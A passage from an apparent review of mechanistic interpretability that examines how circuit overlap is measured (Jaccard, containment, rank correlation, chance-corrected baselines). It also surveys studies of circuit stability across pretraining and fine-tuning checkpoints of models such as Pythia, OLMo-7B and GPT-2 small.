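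When two circuits are the same size, containment is the same in both directions and adds no information beyond Jaccard similarity. Neither measure can then show that one circuit is a good substitute for the other but not vice versa. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) has an example of this. It extracted circuits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for variants of an entity-binding task, in which the model must keep track of which property belongs to which entity. Two of these circuits, P3 and P8, had a Jaccard similarity of 0.46 between their top 5% of edges, so each contained about 63% of the other. The P8 circuit was a fairly good substitute for the P3 circuit, reaching 96% faithfulness on P3's inputs, compared with 108% for P3's own circuit. The P3 circuit reached only 39% on P8's inputs, compared with 93% for P8's own circuit.

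### Top-k lists, ranks and change counts

Researchers who have a score for every item can compare just the highest-scoring ones. Sheng and Fu take the top ten entries from each of two rankings and compute the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. Each comparison can take only eleven values. For example, eight shared entries give 0.67 and nine give 0.82.

A top-ten list also depends on how ties for tenth place are broken. Sheng and Fu compared the attention heads of an ordinary model with those of a version trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. They scored each head by the number of circuit edges assigned to it, and many heads tied. When the software broke ties by head number, the average similarity was 0.67. When it broke them at random, with the same circuits and scores, similarity fell to 0.03, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. A separate ranking based on the measured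 effect of ablating each head gave 0.006, close to the value expected from choosing ten of the 1,024 heads at random. The 0.67 therefore seems to have come mostly from the order in which the heads were numbered. Low overlap isn't surprising between separately trained models, whose head numbers need not correspond, but a tie-breaking rule could inflate overlap between checkpoints of one run in the same way.

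One can also avoid choosing a cutoff. Sun defines a "soft circuit" in which every edge $e$ keeps a score, the average change in loss when one ablates that edge alone:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without edge $e$, and $L$ is the loss on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. Two soft circuits can be compared by ranking all the edges in each and computing Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the six-edge example from the discussion of cutoffs, where a change of 0.002 made two edges swap ranks, the top-five Jaccard similarity is 0.67 but the rank correlation is 0.94.

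Rank correlation has the opposite weakness because it counts every edge equally. Sun's graph of the model gemma-2-2b has more than 79,000 edges, and the order of edges with almost no effect is probably mostly noise. Two rankings that agreed perfectly on the top 100 edges and were random below that would have a correlation close to zero. Rank-biased overlap avoids this by comparing the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, with less weight for each deeper comparison. Sheng and Fu weight each comparison 0.9 times as much as the one before.

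Fine-tuning studies sometimes count changes instead. Wang and colleagues average the changes over $n$ steps from one checkpoint to the next and express the result as a share of the starting circuit:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n\,|C_0|}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of nodes (or edges) that change at step $i$, and $|C_0|$ is the number in the first circuit. If entries and exits both count, a circuit of 100 edges that replaces five at each step has a change rate of 10%. After ten steps, it might have replaced 50 of its original edges, giving a similarity of 0.33 with the first circuit. Or it might have swapped the same five edges back and forth and ended up identical to the first circuit. The change rate is 10% in both cases, so a study that reports it should also compare the first circuit with the last.

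| Measure | What changes it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | Items entering or leaving the circuit | Size and sign of scores; whether the circuit gained or lost items |
| Containment of circuit 1 in circuit 2 | Items of circuit 1 missing from circuit 2 | Size and sign of scores; extra items in circuit 2 |
| Top-k Jaccard | Items crossing rank k | Order within the top k; everything below it |
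| Rank correlation | Changes of order anywhere in the ranking | The size of the gaps between scores |
| Change rate | Every change between successive checkpoints | Size and sign of scores; whether later changes undo earlier ones |

Most methods select edges by absolute score, which ignores sign. If an edge supports the right answer at one checkpoint and works equally strongly against it at the next, it stays in the circuit and Jaccard similarity doesn't change. In a ranking by signed score, such as Sun's, that edge would move from one end to the other.

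None of these measures records what a component does, and the evidence is mixed on whether they track it indirectly. Hanna and colleagues ran GPT-2 small's circuits for several tasks on one another's inputs and found that faithfulness correlated strongly with overlap (0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges). Node overlap alone explained 74% of the variation in faithfulness, edge overlap alone 70%, and the two together 74%, so edge overlap added nothing to the prediction from node overlap. But most pairs of tasks had an edge similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15, while closely related pairs, such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, reached about 0.4. A few closely related pairs may therefore account for much of the correlation. Makou and colleagues note that moderate overlap in that study did not predict faithfulness. In *Circuit Compositions*, the circuits for reversing, swapping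 and shifting shared more nodes than most pairs did, yet performed worse across tasks than other circuits.

### How the two similarities come apart

The extreme case of high node similarity and low edge similarity needs only six nodes. At the first checkpoint, heads $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ each send information to one later head:

$$a_1 \to b_1, \quad a_2 \to b_2, \quad a_3 \to b_3$$

At the second checkpoint, they have exchanged partners:

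$$a_1 \to b_2, \quad a_2 \to b_3, \quad a_3 \to b_1$$

Both circuits contain the same six heads, so node similarity is 1. They have no edge in common, so edge similarity is 0.

Node similarity can also be lower than edge similarity. Suppose a circuit has 20 nodes and 100 edges, and further training adds 10 nodes, each with one edge from an existing node and one edge to another existing node. The new circuit has 30 nodes and 120 edges, including all the old ones. Edge similarity is 100/120 ≈ 0.83, while node similarity is 20/30 ≈ 0.67. Node similarity is lower because a third of the nodes are new, but only a sixth of the edges are.

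This result depends on letting the circuit grow. If the extraction rule fixes the size at 100 edges, the 20 new edges must replace 20 old ones. The two circuits then share 80 of their 120 distinct edges, and edge similarity falls to 0.67. If all the old nodes keep at least one incoming and one outgoing edge, node similarity is also 0.67. The cutoff rule has removed the gap between the two measures, although the model gained the same new connections.

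Node similarity falls most when lightly connected nodes enter or leave the circuit, while edge similarity falls most when well-connected nodes change which nodes they connect to. The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted from Pythia-1.4b average 2,277 edges and involve 44.2% of the model's 384 attention heads, or about 170. Even if the circuits also include all 24 MLP blocks, the average node has about 23 edges, counting both incoming and outgoing ones. Some nodes will have only two or three, but a typical one can lose most of its edges and still be in the circuit.

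### Why noise moves edges more than nodes

Suppose the model hasn't changed at all and one extracts its circuit twice, with small differences in the data. A node has five edges in the first circuit, and each reappears in the second with probability 0.6, independently of the others. If the node counts as present whenever at least one edge survives, its own chance of survival is

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^5 = 1 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.99$$

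If new edges replace the lost ones and the circuit stays the same size, edge similarity will be about 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. Node similarity will be about 0.99 if every node has around five edges and the new edges connect nodes already in the circuit. A model that kept its components and rewired them might produce the same numbers, but here they come entirely from noise. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a similar pattern, in which the same components recur while the top edges vary across splits of the data.

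The calculation's weakest assumption is probably that edges survive independently of one another. Edge attribution patching scores an edge by multiplying the change in the upstream node's output by the gradient at the downstream node's input, so all the edges leaving a head share the first factor and all the edges entering it share the second. If a head's output differs less between the clean and corrupted inputs at a later checkpoint, the scores of all its outgoing edges shrink and may fall below the cutoff together. If a node's five edges always survived or disappeared together, the node would survive with probability 0.6, the same as each edge. The survival probability of real nodes is probably between 0.6 and 0.99.

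The clean-up step lowers the figure too, since it removes nodes that lack either an incoming or an outgoing edge. With two incoming edges and three outgoing ones, the node survives with probability

$$(1 - 0.4^2)(1 - 0.4^3) = 0.84 \times 0.936 \approx 0.79$$

With one incoming edge and four outgoing ones, the probability that the node stays in the circuit is 0.58, slightly lower than for a single edge. Newly selected edges can keep some of these nodes in the circuit, but having many edges doesn't protect a node if they are nearly all incoming or nearly all outgoing.

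Some edges are also more likely to survive than others. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task from GPT-2 small under varying settings. Only 7 edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. This unevenness makes nodes more stable, because one reliable edge is enough to keep a node in the circuit. If one of the five edges survives with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.51, the average is still 0.6, but the node's chance of surviving rises from 0.990 to 0.997 (before any clean-up).

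### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two unrelated circuits will have some items in common just because both are drawn from the same model. Suppose each contains a random share $p$ of all the possible items, independently of the other. An item is in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. When there are many items, the expected Jaccard similarity is therefore close to

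$$J_0 = \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

If the circuits contain different shares $p$ and $q$, the formula becomes $pq/(p+q-pq)$. One can then rescale the observed similarity so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical:

$$J^{*} = \frac{J - J_0}{1 - J_0}$$

For circuits of different sizes, the size cap $m/M$ should replace the 1 in the denominator, so that a pair scores 1 when the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

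The chance baseline is usually far higher for nodes than for edges, because circuits use a large share of a model's nodes and a small share of its edges. The shares below come from Makou and colleagues' study of whether circuits for a copying task depend on how common the words are. "Head participation", the study's term for the share of heads, excludes MLP blocks and presumably means the proportion of heads with at least one edge in the circuit. The observed edge similarity is between circuits from fresh samples of the same kind of input, and the last column applies the correction to it.

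| Model | Heads in circuit | Chance, heads | Edges in circuit | Chance, edges | Observed edge similarity | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 85.0% | 0.74 | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-160m | 68.2% | 0.52 | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410m | 55.9% | 0.39 | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1b | 62.0% | 0.45 | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 44.2% | 0.28 | 2.8% | 0.014 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

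In Pythia-70m, random circuits of these sizes would have a head similarity of 0.74 and an edge similarity of 0.18. Someone who found those values when comparing two checkpoints might report that the model had kept its components and rewired them, even though the circuits overlapped no more than random ones would. Correcting for chance overlap barely affects edge similarity in the larger models, but it matters a good deal for node similarity. A head similarity of 0.90 becomes 0.62 in Pythia-70m and 0.86 in Pythia-1.4b.

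Beating the random baseline is only a minimum check, because real circuits are not random subsets of a model. The 330 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 small used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The frequencies they report imply that the average circuit had at least 45 edges, and 330 random circuits of that size would have used around 12,000 different edges. Some edges score highly on a task almost regardless of the settings, so any two circuits for that task will tend to share them. Overlap above the random baseline therefore shows only that both circuits are concentrated in some of the same parts of the model, not that the mechanism stayed the same.

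Chance similarity also depends on how the random circuits are drawn. The table draws heads and edges separately, but one could draw edges at random and then see which heads they touch. Each head in Pythia-1.4b has 393 possible edges, so a random 2.8% of the graph would give it 11 on average. Nearly every head would then be in every circuit, and chance node similarity would be close to 1 instead of 0.28 (before any clean-up). In the real circuits, the edges are concentrated on fewer than half the heads.

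Sheng and Fu ran this kind of check on their comparison of the ordinary and sparse models. They drew ten edges at random from each model's circuit, replaced each edge with the head it belonged to, and compared the resulting sets of heads. The average similarity was 0.25 on prompts both models solved and 0.23 on near misses. Grouping edges by head can therefore produce a fair amount of overlap even when the edges are chosen at random.

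A better baseline for the claim that a model kept its nodes and changed its wiring would hold the nodes fixed and randomize only the edges between them. In Pythia-1.4b, if the circuits include every MLP block, they contain about 48% of the nodes, and roughly 23% of all possible edges run between those nodes. Each circuit uses about an eighth of those edges. Two circuits with the same nodes and random wiring would then have an edge similarity of about 0.07, which is five times the simple baseline but well below the observed 0.39.

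A similarity score can be significantly higher than one reasonable baseline but not another. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead of heads, the similarity between the ordinary and sparse models was 0.163. This was significantly higher than the 0.126 from a baseline that drew groups uniformly from those that appeared in either model's top ten (p = 0.04). A baseline that favored high-scoring groups gave 0.155, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.32).

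They also repeated the comparison with models of two depths, before any reinforcement learning. On one set of prompts, similarity was 0.14 for the eight-layer models and 0.41 for the four-layer ones, with chance baselines of 0.14 and 0.39. Overlap was therefore close to chance at both depths, and the higher score for the four-layer models is not good evidence that shallower models have much more consistent circuits.

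## Evidence from pretraining checkpoints

Before Tigges and colleagues' 2024 study, researchers had mostly followed mechanisms through training in toy models or small encoders, which process text but don't generate it. Tigges and colleagues instead extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at all 154 checkpoints. They concluded that the heads in a circuit can change while the algorithm stays the same. Their overlap scores bear only on the change in heads, so the claim that the algorithm stays the same depends on a separate causal test.

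### How they built the circuits

Tigges and colleagues used four tasks that even small models can learn: IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns. In the gendered pronoun task, a model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". They scored IOI and gendered pronouns by logit difference, using 70 examples each. They scored the other two by the probability of valid answers minus that of invalid ones, using 200 examples each. They report that larger IOI datasets gave no significantly better results, but equally good circuits may contain different edges.

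The first eleven checkpoints fall within the first 512 training steps, and the rest come every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Name movers appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens, so only three or four checkpoints cover the period when the IOI circuit forms, and well over a hundred come later.

At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues scored the edges with EAP-IG and searched for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the full model's performance, using at most 5% of the edges. They used binary search, which tries a middle size, then a smaller one if the circuit passes or a larger one if it fails. This method can miss the smallest circuit if performance sometimes drops as edges are added. For example, if circuits of 400 and 900 edges pass but one of 600 fails, a search that tries 600 first will never try 400 and will return a circuit of between 600 and 900 edges. A tiny change in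 the model could therefore change the circuit's size a lot, which limits how similar the circuit can be to those at neighboring checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues did find that the number of nodes fluctuates considerably in some models and tasks, with no clear pattern.

### Node overlap over time

Their main measure of stability is a smoothed node similarity. The text describes comparing each checkpoint's nodes with those of all earlier checkpoints, giving more weight to recent ones. However, the printed formula is

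$$\hat{x}_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$$

which averages only two values. An ordinary exponential average would have $\hat{x}_{t-1}$ on the right, so that every earlier value kept some weight, and the missing hat may just be a typo. If the raw similarity is 0.9 throughout except for a single drop to 0.3, the printed formula gives 0.6, 0.6 and then 0.9 again. The ordinary average gives 0.60, 0.75, 0.83 and so on. Either way, the graph shows a sudden change in the circuit as half its real size.

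Larger models had higher similarity and fewer abrupt drops, while the 70-million-parameter and 160-million-parameter models were the most volatile. On the gendered-pronoun task, the circuit's nodes sometimes changed substantially even late in training.

Larger models' curves may be smoother partly because their circuits have more nodes. If each node independently has a 90% chance of surviving to the next checkpoint, the share that survives will typically vary by about 9 percentage points in a circuit of 10 nodes and about 3 in a circuit of 100. This could explain why the larger models' curves have fewer sharp drops, but not why they are higher on average.

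Circuits tended to have more nodes in larger models. The correlation between model size and average node count was 0.9 for Greater-Than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Each correlation was presumably computed from six points, one per model. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the Greater-Than correlation would meet that threshold.

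A measure that favors recent checkpoints can also miss slow change. If a circuit replaces 5% of its nodes at every checkpoint and never brings any back, its similarity to the previous checkpoint is always 0.90. With weights that halve at each step back, the smoothed similarity stays at about 0.83, so the circuit looks stable. But after twenty checkpoints, only 36% of the original nodes remain, and the similarity to the original circuit is 0.22.

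### Overlap with the final circuit

Edge similarity appears only in an appendix, which compares both nodes and edges with those of the final checkpoint. Node similarity fluctuates a lot as it rises over training, while edge similarity rises more smoothly and stays high towards the end. This looks like the opposite of the effect of noisy extraction, which usually disturbs edges more than nodes.

The likely reason is that the edge measure is a *weighted* Jaccard similarity, while the node measure is unweighted. Tigges and colleagues don't give the formula, but the usual one is

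$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min(w_1(e), w_2(e))}{\sum_e \max(w_1(e), w_2(e))}$$

where $w_1(e)$ and $w_2(e)$ are the weights of edge $e$ in the two circuits, with zero for an edge that a circuit lacks. Take the earlier example of a five-edge circuit in which a change of 0.002 made B→C and B→output swap places. Ordinary edge similarity was 0.67. If the weights are the edge scores, weighted similarity is 2.85/2.952, or about 0.97, because the swapped edges had such low scores. Weighting thus removes much of the noise at the cutoff, and the two curves can't show whether the nodes or the edges were more stable.

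Nor does a rising curve show that the circuit is settling down. Similarity to the final circuit has to reach 1 at the final checkpoint, and even the imaginary circuit that keeps replacing 5% of its nodes produces an upward trend:

| Checkpoints before the end | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes still shared with the final circuit | 36% | 60% | 77% | 95% | 100% |
| Similarity to the final circuit | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1 |

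The shape of the curve is more informative than its direction. The curve gets steeper towards the end under constant replacement, but should rise early and then flatten if the circuit settles. The edge similarity curve climbs slowly and remains high at the end, which fits settling better than constant replacement.

### Heads that lose their roles

Tigges and colleagues also tracked what individual heads do. To score a head as a name mover, they calculated the output it would produce if it attended only to a name, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens whose logits the output raised most. They used a similar test on numbers, days and months for successor heads, which help with Greater-Than by raising the logit of the next item in a sequence ("Friday" after "Thursday").

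In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost its successor behavior towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 showed more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level throughout. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other components make up for a lost one, may contribute to this stability, but they didn't test this explanation.

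Node similarity may not detect such a change. If the old successor head stays in the circuit for another reason and the new one was already there, the node list doesn't change. Role scores are therefore a useful addition to overlap, although they don't show whether the heads with the right roles work together in the same way.

### Testing the steps of the algorithm

Tigges and colleagues first worked out the IOI algorithm in Pythia-160m at the end of training. It has much the same three steps as the algorithm in GPT-2 small. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, detect the repeated name. In larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the same token, also do this. S-inhibition heads then use this information to steer the name-mover heads towards the other name, and copy-suppression heads help at the output by lowering the repeated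 name's logit.

For each step, they used path patching to measure how much of the relevant effect comes from heads with the expected role:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_{h \in K} |e(h)|}{\sum_{h} |e(h)|}$$

Here $e(h)$ is the change in the logit difference from patching head $h$ along the path, and $K$ is the set of heads that pass the test for the role. The sum in the denominator covers every head that could affect that step.

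| Step | Path tested | Test for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Heads → S-inhibition heads | Above-average induction or duplicate-token score |
| Direct attention to the other name | Heads → name movers | Removing the head's positional signal lowers the logit difference and shifts the name movers' attention to the repeated name |
| Produce the answer | Heads → output | Copying or copy-suppression score above 10% |

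An invented example with four heads shows why this ratio can stay constant when heads swap roles. The numbers are the absolute direct effects on the logit difference:

| Head | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.6 (name mover) | 0.1 (no role) |
| Q | 0.2 (no role) | 1.5 (name mover) |
| R | 0.6 (copy suppression) | 0.7 (copy suppression) |
| S | 0.4 (no role) | 0.5 (no role) |

Heads with a recognized role account for 2.2 of the total effect of 2.8 at both checkpoints, a ratio of 79%. The two lists of those heads have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.33, because Q has replaced P. If S had instead become important in some unrecognized way, with an effect of 3.0 at the second checkpoint, the ratio would have fallen to 42%.

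Tigges and colleagues calculated these ratios for models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, starting once every type of head had appeared in the circuit. They tested every later checkpoint of the smallest model and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger ones. The ratios generally stayed above 50%, and the one for producing the answer stayed above 70%. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

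I think this is much better evidence for a stable algorithm than node or edge similarity.

This score depends on what each head does and which heads read its output, so it can stay the same even if every head changes. It can also detect a change that overlap does not. In the earlier example, a head starts to mark the last-mentioned name instead of the repeated one. That head would probably fail the test for detecting repetition, which would lower the ratio for that step.

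The test can still miss changes. When a ratio is 50%, half of the measured effect comes from heads without a recognized role, and those heads could change what they do without affecting the ratio. The total excludes MLP blocks, so they could take over some of the work undetected. The standard for detecting repetition is also fairly loose, since many heads will score above average on one of two measures, although Tigges and colleagues also checked these heads' attention patterns by hand. That step pools induction heads with duplicate-token heads, so a model could switch from one way of detecting repetition to the other and keep the same score.

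Tigges and colleagues ran this test on one task in one family of models, and they caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. They also began measuring only after the circuit had formed, so their result is compatible with the finding in *Copying Before Suppression* that a different arrangement comes before the mature IOI circuit.

### Changing roles in OLMo-7B

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo-7B, a larger model with public checkpoints, recalls facts. They used 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens of training, plus the final model, trained on 2.7 trillion tokens. Their dataset has 160 facts of ten types, such as countries' capitals and films' directors, and includes only facts that the final model reliably gets right.

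They thought EAP-IG would take too much compute for a model of this size, so they used information flow routes instead. This method works backwards from the output, keeping the components and connections that contribute more than a threshold amount to what comes next. Because it doesn't patch anything, it needs no corrupted inputs, but it also gives weaker evidence that the model depends on a component.

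Hakimi and colleagues then sorted the heads by when they contribute. General heads contribute throughout a sentence, while entity heads contribute mainly at the subject and the answer. Relation-answer heads contribute to answers of one type, such as capitals, and answer-specific heads contribute only to the answers to individual facts. They classified the remaining heads as deactivated.

The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads rose from 94 to 233 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. If those are the counts for the first snapshot and the final model, the similarity between the two can't exceed 0.40 for general heads or 0.11 for answer-specific heads. Low early overlap in this study therefore partly reflects the growing number of active heads, and doesn't necessarily mean the model discarded its early heads.

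Hakimi and colleagues also estimated how likely a head is to keep its role from one snapshot to the next, usually about 21 billion tokens later:

| Role | Chance of keeping it | Most common change |
|---|---|---|
| General | 95% | To relation-answer (4%) |
| Entity | 45% | To general or relation-answer (21% each) |
| Relation-answer | 72% | To general (11%) |
| Answer-specific | 48% | To deactivated (29%) |
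| Deactivated | 96% | To answer-specific (3%) |

For answer-specific heads, even the last snapshot before the final model has a similarity of only 0.2 with it. Hakimi and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads change roles frequently, but the snapshot was taken at 838 billion tokens, almost 1.9 trillion tokens before the final model.

Another explanation for much of the turnover, which the transition figures seem to support, is that many of the same heads keep crossing the threshold in both directions. If 48% of answer-specific heads keep their role and the total stays about the same, neighboring snapshots have a similarity of roughly 0.32. Over a gap about 90 times as long, similarity falls only to 0.2, while two random sets of 99 heads would have a similarity of about 0.05. If heads that lost the role were no more likely than others to regain it, the overlap should have fallen close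 to that chance level. Hakimi and colleagues report that the overall trends hold under other reasonable thresholds, but this doesn't rule out repeated crossings by individual heads.

The MLP blocks appeared steadier, and most kept a general role. Hakimi and colleagues point out that this may be partly an artifact. They used a threshold of 0.9 for MLP blocks and 0.1 for heads, and each block contains so many neurons that some part of it is likely to be useful almost everywhere. The same problem affects node similarity in general, because a large component can stay in the circuit while the neurons that matter inside it change.

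### New facts and new training data

Training a pretrained model further on new text allows a more controlled experiment. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained four models, including GPT-2 small, on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, city, degree, university and employer. Throughout training, they extracted circuits with EAP-IG and kept the number of edges fixed for each model, so changes in circuit size can't explain changes in edge similarity.

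Both node similarity and edge similarity to the final circuit rose steadily. They rose quickly at first and then more slowly, which is the pattern one would expect from a circuit that settles. Ou and colleagues found a turning point at about the same time in the circuit's entropy,

$$H = -\sum_e P(e)\log P(e)$$

where $P(e)$ is the edge's share of the total absolute score. Entropy is high when many edges matter about equally and low when a few dominate. It fell quickly until epoch 7 in GPT-2 small (an epoch is one pass through the training data), epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the other two models, then more slowly. Ou and colleagues interpret this as a formation phase, in which the model assembles the circuit, followed by an optimization phase, in which it improves the computation inside a mostly fixed structure.

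They also tested whether the difference in edges affected performance. They took the circuit's layout from four moments (the start, just before the turning point, just after it, and the end) and imposed each layout on GPT-2 small at every checkpoint. By the end of training, the two later layouts performed 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. The new edges evidently improved performance, which the similarity scores alone could not have shown.

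However, these circuits are fairly dense. Ou and colleagues kept 8,000 edges in GPT-2 small, or about a quarter of the edges if the graph has separate query, key and value inputs. Two random circuits of that size would have an edge similarity of about 0.14. Circuits this dense may also include most of the model's components, in which case node similarity cannot vary much.

A change in the training data can have a large effect on a circuit late in pretraining. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from a run of about 4 trillion tokens. Eight come from the main stage of training and two from final stages called anneals, each of which uses about 51 billion tokens of curated text and a falling learning rate. The paper measures a circuit's necessity, which is how much the model's performance depends on it. The IOI circuit's necessity was 50 to 70% from 9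 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, then fell to 9 to 13% after the anneals.

This could mean that the model had adopted a different mechanism, or that other components could now do the same job. The circuit's definition may also matter, since the circuit appears to contain only components that recur across nearly all examples. On IOI, a related measure of this recurrence fell to 7% after the anneals. If fewer components were shared, the circuit would be less necessary even if the model still processed each example in a similar way. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a circuit that is stable over a long stretch of similar data will remain stable when the data changes.

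The choice of score can also affect the apparent trend. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares verb-agreement circuits across languages at successive checkpoints of the multilingual model BLOOM-1b7. The circuits generally became more alike during training. This trend was clearer when the score was the logit of the right verb form than when it was based on contrasting minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one respect. Some pairs of languages converged early and then leveled off, while others converged gradually.

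### Separate training runs

All these comparisons rely on head labels, which don't carry over to separately trained models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (ICML 2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues matched heads by their behavior instead. They trained 50 copies of each two-, four- and eight-layer model and five of each 12-layer model, changing only the random starting point.

They gave every copy the same prompts and recorded how much attention each head paid from each token to every other. For a head $h$ in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern, then averaged that similarity over all the other copies:

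$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{j}\, s_n(h, j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies and $s_n(h,j)$ is the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of $h$ and head $j$ of copy $n$. A value of 1 means that every other copy has a head with the same pattern.

In the deeper models, the middle layers were generally the least stable. In one eight-layer model, for example, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly. AdamW, a training algorithm with a different form of weight decay (a pressure that keeps weights small), made heads in the deeper models more consistent and barely changed how well the models predicted text.

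The dip in the middle layers may be partly due to how heads are matched. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. A head that resembles many others will have a good match in another copy of the model by chance, just as two large circuits overlap by chance. The measure also compares only where heads attend, so two heads with the same pattern could move different information.

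Hakimi and colleagues saw nearly the opposite pattern within a single training run, where heads in layers 10 to 18 of OLMo-7B's 32 layers changed roles less often than those in early and late layers. The comparison is loose because the models and measures differ, but the two findings are compatible. Middle-layer heads could settle into roles early in a run and keep them, even if those roles differ between runs. High overlap between checkpoints would then be weak evidence that another run of the same model would produce the same circuit.

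Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was much more consistent across copies than the heads that write to it. Different sets of heads can evidently produce similar information in combination, which may be why Pythia-160m could still do the task when a name mover was replaced. Matching heads by behavior could help identify such replacements within a single run too, by showing whether a pattern that disappears from one head appears in another.

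## Evidence from fine-tuning checkpoints

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples. The claim that a model keeps its nodes and changes its edges comes mainly from a study in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on arithmetic. Earlier research had suggested that fine-tuning mostly strengthens the circuit a model already has. Prakash and colleagues (2024) reported this for entity tracking in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, and another group then studied this effect in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

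### Strengthening and reversing the IOI circuit

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs. At each stage they looked for the circuit by hand, using the path-patching procedure that had produced the original 26-head circuit. They also ran the original circuit inside the fine-tuned model. The last column shows the gap between the two circuits' logit differences.

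| Epochs | Full model's logit difference | New circuit's | Gap to the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

After three epochs, the original heads still supplied about 81% of the new circuit's logit difference, and after 100 epochs about 98%. Some new heads joined the circuit, but they had the same functions as existing ones. Most of the improvement came from the original heads writing more strongly to the residual stream. Some backup name movers, which normally copy a name only if the name movers fail, became ordinary name movers. The direct contribution of one of them, head 10 of layer 10, rose from 0.4 to 1.8. This head was already in the circuit, so a list of nodes would not show its change of role.

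In another experiment, researchers trained the model to give the wrong answer by ending sentences with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the average logit difference had gone from 3.55 to −11.06. The name mover they examined most closely, head 9 of layer 9, now raised the repeated name's logit and lowered the other name's. The heads that had worked against the right answer also reversed, and disabling the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect. A few new heads appeared, but most of the change was in heads already in the circuit. Node similarity can therefore be high even when the model has learned the opposite rule.

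When Chhabra and colleagues retrained this model on correct sentences, the original roles came back, and the circuit they found was 96% faithful. Comparing only the first and last circuits would not have shown the reversal in between.

Their conclusion that fine-tuning added no new mechanisms is less certain, because the search procedure tests for roles researchers already knew about. GPT-2 small also gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99% of IOI sentences before fine-tuning, which left little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues chose arithmetic for this reason.

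### Teaching a model arithmetic

Their main model was Pythia-1.4B, and they repeated the addition and subtraction experiment on gpt-neo-2.7B and opt-6.7B. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, so there are few numbers to train, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights instead.

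| Task | Accuracy before | After LoRA, rank 32 | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Addition and subtraction up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% | 63.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Number sequences | 15.7% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
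| Linear functions | 32.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

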